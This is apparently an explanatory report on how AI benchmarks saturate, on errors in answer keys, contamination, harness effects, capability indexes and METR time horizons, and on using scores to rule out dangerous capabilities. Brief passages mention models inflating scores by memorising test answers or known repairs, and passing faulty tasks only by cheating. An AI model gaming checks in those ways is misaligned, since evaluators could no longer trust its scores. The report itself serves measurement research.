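A two-point lead on a large test is almost six standard errors if the standard error is calculated from the full sample size, which is clear evidence of a real difference between the two models. If the calculation uses the square root of the sample size instead, the same lead barely falls in the high-saturation range and is treated as noise.

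Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. On the largest ones, the ordinary standard error is so small that almost any gap would count as real. Another reason for caution is that the standard error covers only chance differences in which questions are on the test. Scores also shift with prompts, settings and grading, and adding questions does not shrink those shifts. But the square root is not an estimate of this extra noise. It makes the standard error about 3 times as large on a test of 100 questions and 10 times as large on a test of 10,000, a pattern the researchers do not derive from measurements.

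To test how much this choice matters, the survey repeated its analysis with the full sample. Only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of its five saturation categories, which run from very low to very high. The ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Since a larger n_eff can only lower S, the full sample would put at most 29 benchmarks in the top two categories, and probably far fewer. The survey is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

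GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, shows the effect on a real test. The five best scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, range from 93.7 to 96.0 percent. S is 0.93 (very high saturation) when calculated with the square root of the number of questions, and 0.34 (moderate saturation) with the full number. By either calculation, the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is not statistically significant.

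The index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models cluster far below the ceiling, because S depends only on the gap between scores and its error. If the top scores in the example were 41 and 39 percent, S would be 0.92, higher than for 95 and 93, because random error is largest in the middle of the scale. The researchers use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the index does not measure how far scores could still rise. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant, which would be better evidence of a slowdown in AI than saturation is.

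### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks were slightly more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9 percent of benchmarks from the past two years and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent factors when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

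The other factor was test size. Larger tests had lower saturation, and the researchers recommend them to keep telling models apart. The link between size and saturation comes partly from the formula, because even with the square root, more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower S for the same gap.

Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but tests that resist saturation can still become saturated quickly. The paper lists ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the tests that had stayed unsaturated, but in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, five models from two developers score 97.5 or 98.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI.

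Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping questions secret delays saturation, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from a half to a quarter, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least two of those four were saturated, and secrecy would then appear to have no effect.

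Test makers also use secrecy to keep answers out of the training data. A high score on a private test is then better evidence of real ability, even if models saturate it just as soon. Test makers still value this protection. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, announced in October that 60 percent of its main index now comes from tests with private questions or answers.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months

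The hardest tier of FrontierMath shows how fast models can saturate a test even when nearly all of its problems are private. Most of its problem writers are mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program can check. Epoch AI, which runs the test, initially warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

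| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | original | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% |

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch on 11 July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports a score of 6.3 percent for o4-mini, which corresponds to 3 of the 48 private problems.

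The test conditions changed several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that for the October result, staff typed the problems into the companies' apps, where the models could search the web. In November, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. Some of the earlier low scores may therefore reflect the old limit as well as the models' ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that three of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were counted as wrong because of technical failures, which may have lowered its score by up to 6 points.

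The largest change was the June 2026 revision, which corrected or removed many faulty problems. Part of the jump from 38 to 83 percent therefore came from the revision rather than from better models. If errors made 40 percent of the original problems unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Pro had already earned about 63 percent of the obtainable points.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 percent means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. A later model can solve at most one more. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to the intended one.

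Tier 4 scores will now stay flat however much models improve at mathematics, so Epoch AI has moved on to problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The budget is $300 per problem. Of the five AI systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four solved none.

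### ARC-AGI-3 under two sets of conditions

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in March 2026. Players have to work out what the goal is and how the game works. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score reflects efficiency as well as success, by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it.

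ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

The two results differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write between turns. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows some of Astra's scores at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

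| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort adds 45 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but with the provider adapter the scores are all within 2 points of each other, and a reader could conclude that extra effort makes no difference. Whether the benchmark is saturated therefore depends on the software around the model.

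Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent, but according to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands team's harness. If that result is right, most of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table comes from the harness. Astra still leads under the standard conditions, by 62.7 percent to 30.2 percent.

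OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the disagreement about the right conditions for testing models. ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. Commercial developers adapt the harness to each model, so their scores are closer to the performance customers will get. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

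ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change. The foundation had expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. But the foundation does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations, and the foundation had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

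### Errors in the answer key

Epoch AI also badly underestimated the number of errors in its FrontierMath test. Experts first reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In 2026, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, then had mathematicians check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the AI review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After the human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent of the original 350 in total. It puts the error rates at 43 percent for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent for Tier 4.

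Such problems are useful because they are difficult, but this also makes them hard to check. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and a reviewer who works quickly may miss the same subtlety that the author missed. Models that can solve the problems can help find the mistakes, so an audit may happen only when scores are already close to the true ceiling.

A flawed answer key can make scores level off while models are still improving. Suppose 40 percent of a test's listed answers are wrong, and four successive models solve 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent of the sound questions but get no credit on the rest. Their scores will be about 30, 48, 57 and 59 percent. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100 will see the gains shrink from 18 points to 2 and may conclude that the remaining questions are too hard for AI. In the terms of Akhtar and colleagues, the analyst would be mistaking saturation for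 stagnation.

Something similar may have happened with Tiers 1 to 3. In October 2025, before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined how many problems models could solve given many attempts. GPT-5 solved 46 percent of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of these had not been solved in any other run. All the runs of all the models together had solved 57 percent, and further attempts seemed to add few new problems to that total.

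The later audit found errors in 43 percent of these problems, which leaves exactly 57 percent without errors. The match is partly a coincidence, because an error does not always make a problem unsolvable. For example, a model may make the same mistake as the author. But errors in the answer key probably explain much of the apparent limit on the models.

Individual corrections can also change the comparison between models. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gave to one Tier 4 problem. Each Tier 4 problem is worth 2 points, and an error like this lowers the scores of only the models that can solve the problem. In a public sample problem, the question contained a mistake. Several models correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key was for the question the author had meant to ask.

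MMLU is a milder case, with a ceiling of about 93 percent. The ceiling is less clear on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions from many fields. In OpenAI's comparison, four leading models that could use tools scored between 57 and 65 percent. The questions they missed could be hard, faulty or both. The test's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since produced a refined version with 1,000 questions. When Artificial Analysis ran it, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on questions that require reasoning, but only 58 and 50 percent, respectively, on those that require knowledge. That difference could be due to gaps in the models' knowledge or to any remaining errors about obscure facts, which are hard for a reviewer to catch.

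On programming tests, the fault usually lies in the automatic checks of whether a solution works. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail, many have checks that reject working solutions. Some checks accept only one way of writing the code, and others require behaviour that isn't in the task description.

As models improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures. The shares below assume that 35 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which is within Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 percent, and that every model fails all 35.

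| Score | Failed tasks | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 14% |
| 81% | 95 | 37% |
| 90% | 50 | 70% |

When a model scores 50 percent, a developer who studies its failures will mostly find real weaknesses, but at 90 percent most of the effort will go into tasks that no model can pass without cheating.

### Scores above the honest ceiling

Contamination raises scores, whereas a flawed answer key lowers them. A model that has seen the test in training can reproduce even the key's wrong answers, which it would not reach by reasoning, and so score higher than a faultless solver.

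Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. A faultless solver scores 900. A weaker model can solve only 85 percent of the sound questions, but it has memorised the key for 600 questions, including 60 of the faulty ones. It gets those 600 right, plus 85 percent of the other 360 sound questions, for a total of 906, which is higher than the faultless solver's score. A score above what a faultless solver could get is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, although it could also mean that the auditors overestimated the number of errors.

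The same thing can happen on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from public software projects. A model that reproduces the original repair from its training data can pass a check that rejects any other working solution. OpenAI found that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflected how much of those projects a model had been trained on.

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer has not. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI has and 55 percent of those it does not, the opposite of what leaked answers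 would produce. On Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI has all the questions but not all the solutions, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the rest. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, and with such small groups the comparison could reveal only a large effect.

A test made from events after the model's training is a stronger check. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the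 whole drop. But Astra's perfect score did not mean it could exploit every flaw of this kind.

Training can contaminate a benchmark even if it doesn't include the exact questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier ARC-AGI tests, argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this creates new forms of contamination. Keeping the questions secret offers little protection, because a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may do well on a private set and still fail at an unfamiliar kind of task.

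### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

A low score can show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose any model able to carry out a certain cyberattack could also solve at least half of the tasks on a test. If a model scores 10 percent, an evaluator can conclude that it cannot carry out the attack. Once models saturate a test, their scores can no longer rule out the skill, as Anthropic found with its AI-research tasks.

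That inference fails if evaluators have not brought out the model's best performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with low effort and the standard harness, and an evaluator who saw only that result would have badly underestimated it. A flawed answer key can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model. If faulty questions limit the score on a test to 60 percent, even a perfect solver will never reach an alarm threshold of 70 percent.

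Replacing a saturated test gets more expensive as models improve, because the new tasks have to be longer and harder. If a test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two people attempt each one, the human baseline will take 3,200 hours of work and probably cost more than a million dollars. Models may also saturate the new test before it is ready. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests in early 2026, the company instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no.

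In early 2026, one AI evaluator predicted that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. That date is still months away, and many tests are not yet saturated. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found considerable room for improvement on all nine tests in its index. The best model scored 46 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, and 63 percent on a set of scientific research tasks.

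Some of this room for higher scores comes from how the questions were selected. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the other 40. If it can also solve the 30 dropped questions, it would score about 84 percent on the full set. Dropping the easier questions makes the test better at separating strong models, but the lower scores that result do not mean the models are less capable.

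For cyberattacks, the prediction has in effect already come true, even though models can still score higher on the tests. Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another test of turning software flaws into attacks, and 39.0 percent on the newer version of ExploitBench. Yet OpenAI concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In expert-led assessments without the usual safeguards, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in browsers with strong protections.

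An unsaturated test can rule out a danger only if someone has shown that the danger requires a higher score than the model achieved. Astra's score of 3 percent on the Erdős problems is good evidence that it could not solve most of them within the $300 budget, but not that it is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

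## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, nobody can directly compare 95 percent on the old test with 20 percent on the new one. Results from models that have taken both tests can be used to place the scores on a common scale. Exam boards use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different papers. Their method, item response theory, is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

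*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies a simple version to AI. It treats each benchmark as if it were a single question, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. The formula is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope α_b is larger when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level.

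Suppose a model scores 95.3 percent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3. The log-odds of that score are 3, and dividing by the slope gives 1, so the model's capability is 1 unit above the difficulty, or 2. The same model scores 18.2 percent on a harder benchmark that also has a slope of 3. The log-odds of that score are −1.5, so the model's capability is half a unit below the harder benchmark's difficulty, which must be 2.5. A later model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 81.8 percent, which puts its capability at 3. The two models are therefore one unit apart, although the later one never took the easy benchmark. In practice the harder benchmark's slope is also unknown, so at least two models have to take both benchmarks to link them.

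### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself and collected the other scores from outside sources. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since those models do little to link the benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

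The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore anchored the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so a model one unit more capable than another has 2.7 times the odds of success on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

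### Steady capability and flattening scores

Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers fitted the scale without release dates or training compute and added the dates only afterwards, so no assumption about time forced the points onto a straight line.

Capability on the combined scale can rise in a straight line even if every benchmark levels off. The table continues the two-benchmark example for models that gain half a unit a year.

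| Year | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 95% | 18% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 99.9% | 95% |

At a score s, the score rises at a rate of α_b × s × (1 − s) per unit of capability. With a slope α_b of 3, that is 75 points per unit at a score of 50 percent but only 3 points per unit at 99 percent. The easy benchmark therefore shows most of the progress in the first two years, and the hard one shows most of it from the third year on. Epoch AI's scale has no maximum, but each test used to build it does, so an analyst will need a third test to measure further progress once the hard benchmark nears its maximum in year 6.

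### The forecast for 2028 and the path since

Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, a further gain equal to three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) even if developers stopped increasing training compute, so stopping might cut the pace by almost half. They also found that a line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived at that point.

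Epoch AI maintains a current version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index uses the same equation as the paper but different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150 on the index and were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. With this conversion, the paper's values for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and o3 are within about a point of their current index values. The paper's trend of 0.55 units a year converts to 13 points a year, and its forecast for October 2028 converts to about 192.

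| Date | New record | Index value | The 2025 forecast, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 154 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 164 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 166 |

The forecast was almost exactly right until June and has been too low since. Even the top of the paper's 95 percent interval, 0.67 units a year from GPT-5 onwards, would have put the record at only about 170 by November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's contribution to AI research could speed up progress, but note that Fable 5.2's score is just one data point.

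The record score on the index rises in jumps, so short stretches of the graph can mislead. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and the end of August 2026, a period of nearly three months in which the trend line rose by about 3 points. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record by more than 6 points.

### Evidence of a change in speed

Two straight lines fit the history of the index better than one. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. The pace roughly doubled in both analyses, but the earlier one dates the change to five months before the first reasoning model appeared.

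To test how far such a finding can be trusted, Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never changed speed and ran their detection method on them. The method wrongly detected a change in 38 percent of cases on average. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their threshold of a twofold change. They did not simulate a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the index, the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and two scales that Epoch AI built, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, which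 supports the case for acceleration. On WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The comparison was also better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown, because six of the eight curves can only hold steady or speed up. Only the two made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown.

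### A second index

Artificial Analysis launched its own long-run scale, the Progress Index, in October 2026. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and the tests change from version to version. The October version added two tests, dropped three and revised three more. On that version, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download now or will soon be able to) was 12 points behind the leader instead of 3. A reader who plotted the old and new scores on one graph could easily mistake the change of tests for a change in the models.

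The Progress Index is meant to avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis estimates it with item response theory and describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The index uses the company's own evaluations, and the graph in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Because one organisation runs all the tests, differences in prompts and software should distort the comparison less than they do in Epoch AI's mixed collection, but the choice of tests is narrower. The Progress Index is also too new to have a forecasting record, and most of the objections to Epoch AI's scale apply to it as well because the two use similar methods.

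### One number for many skills

A single capability value does not show when a model is good at programming but poor at interpreting images. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted explained, on average, 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Its errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

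The researchers accept that capability has more than one dimension, but defend the single number as a simple starting point that still predicts most scores well. That defence is fair for the long-run trend, since the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much larger than these differences in specialisation. But two models with equal index values may perform very differently on a particular job, so the index does not help someone choose between them. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity for that purpose.

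### The choice of benchmarks

The scale can measure only what its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a small group of benchmarks. But every subset came from the same collection, which the researchers say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and leaving out benchmarks at random cannot correct that bias.

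They also checked whether developers had inflated their models' estimated capability by training for particular tests. They compared estimates from nine recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with estimates from ten on which none had. The first group gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large, so they found no significant evidence of inflation. However, publishing a score is only a rough sign that a company trained for the test, and a company could have trained for some of the other ten.

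Known errors in answer keys are easier to handle. The original formula assumes that scores run from 0 to 100 percent. For the current index, Epoch AI first adjusts each benchmark for guessing and for known faults, such as those in the old version of FrontierMath, but it can't correct for errors that no one has found.

### Scores near zero and near 100 percent

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 1 percent on a new test. The formula gives a difficulty of 3.4 with a slope of 5, and 4.8 with a slope of 2. If the highest model capability rises by 0.55 units a year, it would reach 3.4 in less than two years and 4.8 in more than four. Scores near the floor barely distinguish these cases, as with any S-curve. This uncertainty affects forecasts for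 a single new test far more than estimates of today's models' capability, which are based mostly on other benchmarks.

A perfect score causes a similar problem. It has infinite log-odds, so the formula would require infinite capability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current fit replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on the index scale, 99.9 percent corresponds to an index value of 178. If Epoch AI had chosen 99 percent instead, a perfect score would correspond to 167. Tim H (2026) criticises this replacement in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

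A model's other scores reduce the effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. Under that rule, a future model that scored above 90 percent on every test would get no index value.

The criticism concerns a method that Epoch AI adopted in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change, which replaces a single best estimate for each model with a range of plausible values. This makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved index values by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It therefore does not explain the 12-point rise in the record since June.

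### Whether "linear" depends on the scale

The remaining objection is that capability has no natural unit, so a straight line on one scale may be a curve on another. Suppose capability C rises by 0.55 a year. An analyst could instead report e^C, which would accelerate, or 1 − e^(−C), which would level off, and rewrite the formula to match. All three versions rank the models in the same order and predict the same scores.

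| Year | C | e^C | 1 − e^(−C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 8.2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 14.2 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 24.5 | 0.96 |

Progress is steady in the second column, accelerates in the third, and levels off towards 1 in the fourth.

The reason to prefer C is that it gives all benchmarks curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If real benchmarks behave like that, stretching one part of the scale would distort some of the curves. An analyst could still shift the whole scale or stretch it evenly, but neither change bends a straight line. However, the shape of a benchmark's curve depends on how its designers mixed easy and hard tasks, and they had no reason to aim for a logistic function.

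Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did. The two shapes are similar in the middle of the range, so they should give similar trends. The check therefore suggests that small departures from the logistic curve would not change the trends much, but it does not test large ones.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. Many people found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although in the paper the first is about 0.6 units and the second about 1 unit. The researchers suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, and that sparse data make the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. Equal steps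 on the scale may also not be equally useful to people. To give the units more meaning, the researchers relate them to the length of tasks that models can complete.

Some conclusions hold on any smooth scale that keeps the models in the same order. If progress suddenly doubled in speed in 2024, it did so on every such scale, because changing the scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after a given moment by the same factor. But a gradual acceleration or slowdown over several years can disappear on a different scale. On any of these scales, the records set in September and November 2026 are evidence against a complete halt.

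## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Epoch AI's index can keep rising after individual tests level off, but a gain of 10 points has no obvious practical meaning. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) presented the time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks at which a model should succeed half the time. METR chose this measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. The time experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

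### From test results to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

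Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task, and α and β are constants for the model. Each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The log-odds are zero at a 50 percent chance of success, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

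| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of about 24 minutes. METR publishes both horizons and finds they grow at similar rates. It does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also badly distort that horizon.

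A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

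The task lengths also reflect how long the work takes someone new to it. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background that regular staff have. An employee who knows the project might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

### Why the scale has no maximum

Unlike a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100, the time horizon has no upper limit, because tasks can always be longer. If a model gets better at long tasks, its curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. A plateau in the time horizon would therefore be better evidence that capability has leveled off than a plateau in an ordinary score would be.

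Test designers cannot lengthen a task simply by adding more work, however. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who understands the earlier ones. Such tasks are hard to write, and timing people on them costs more as the tasks get longer.

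### The original trend and the faster ones since

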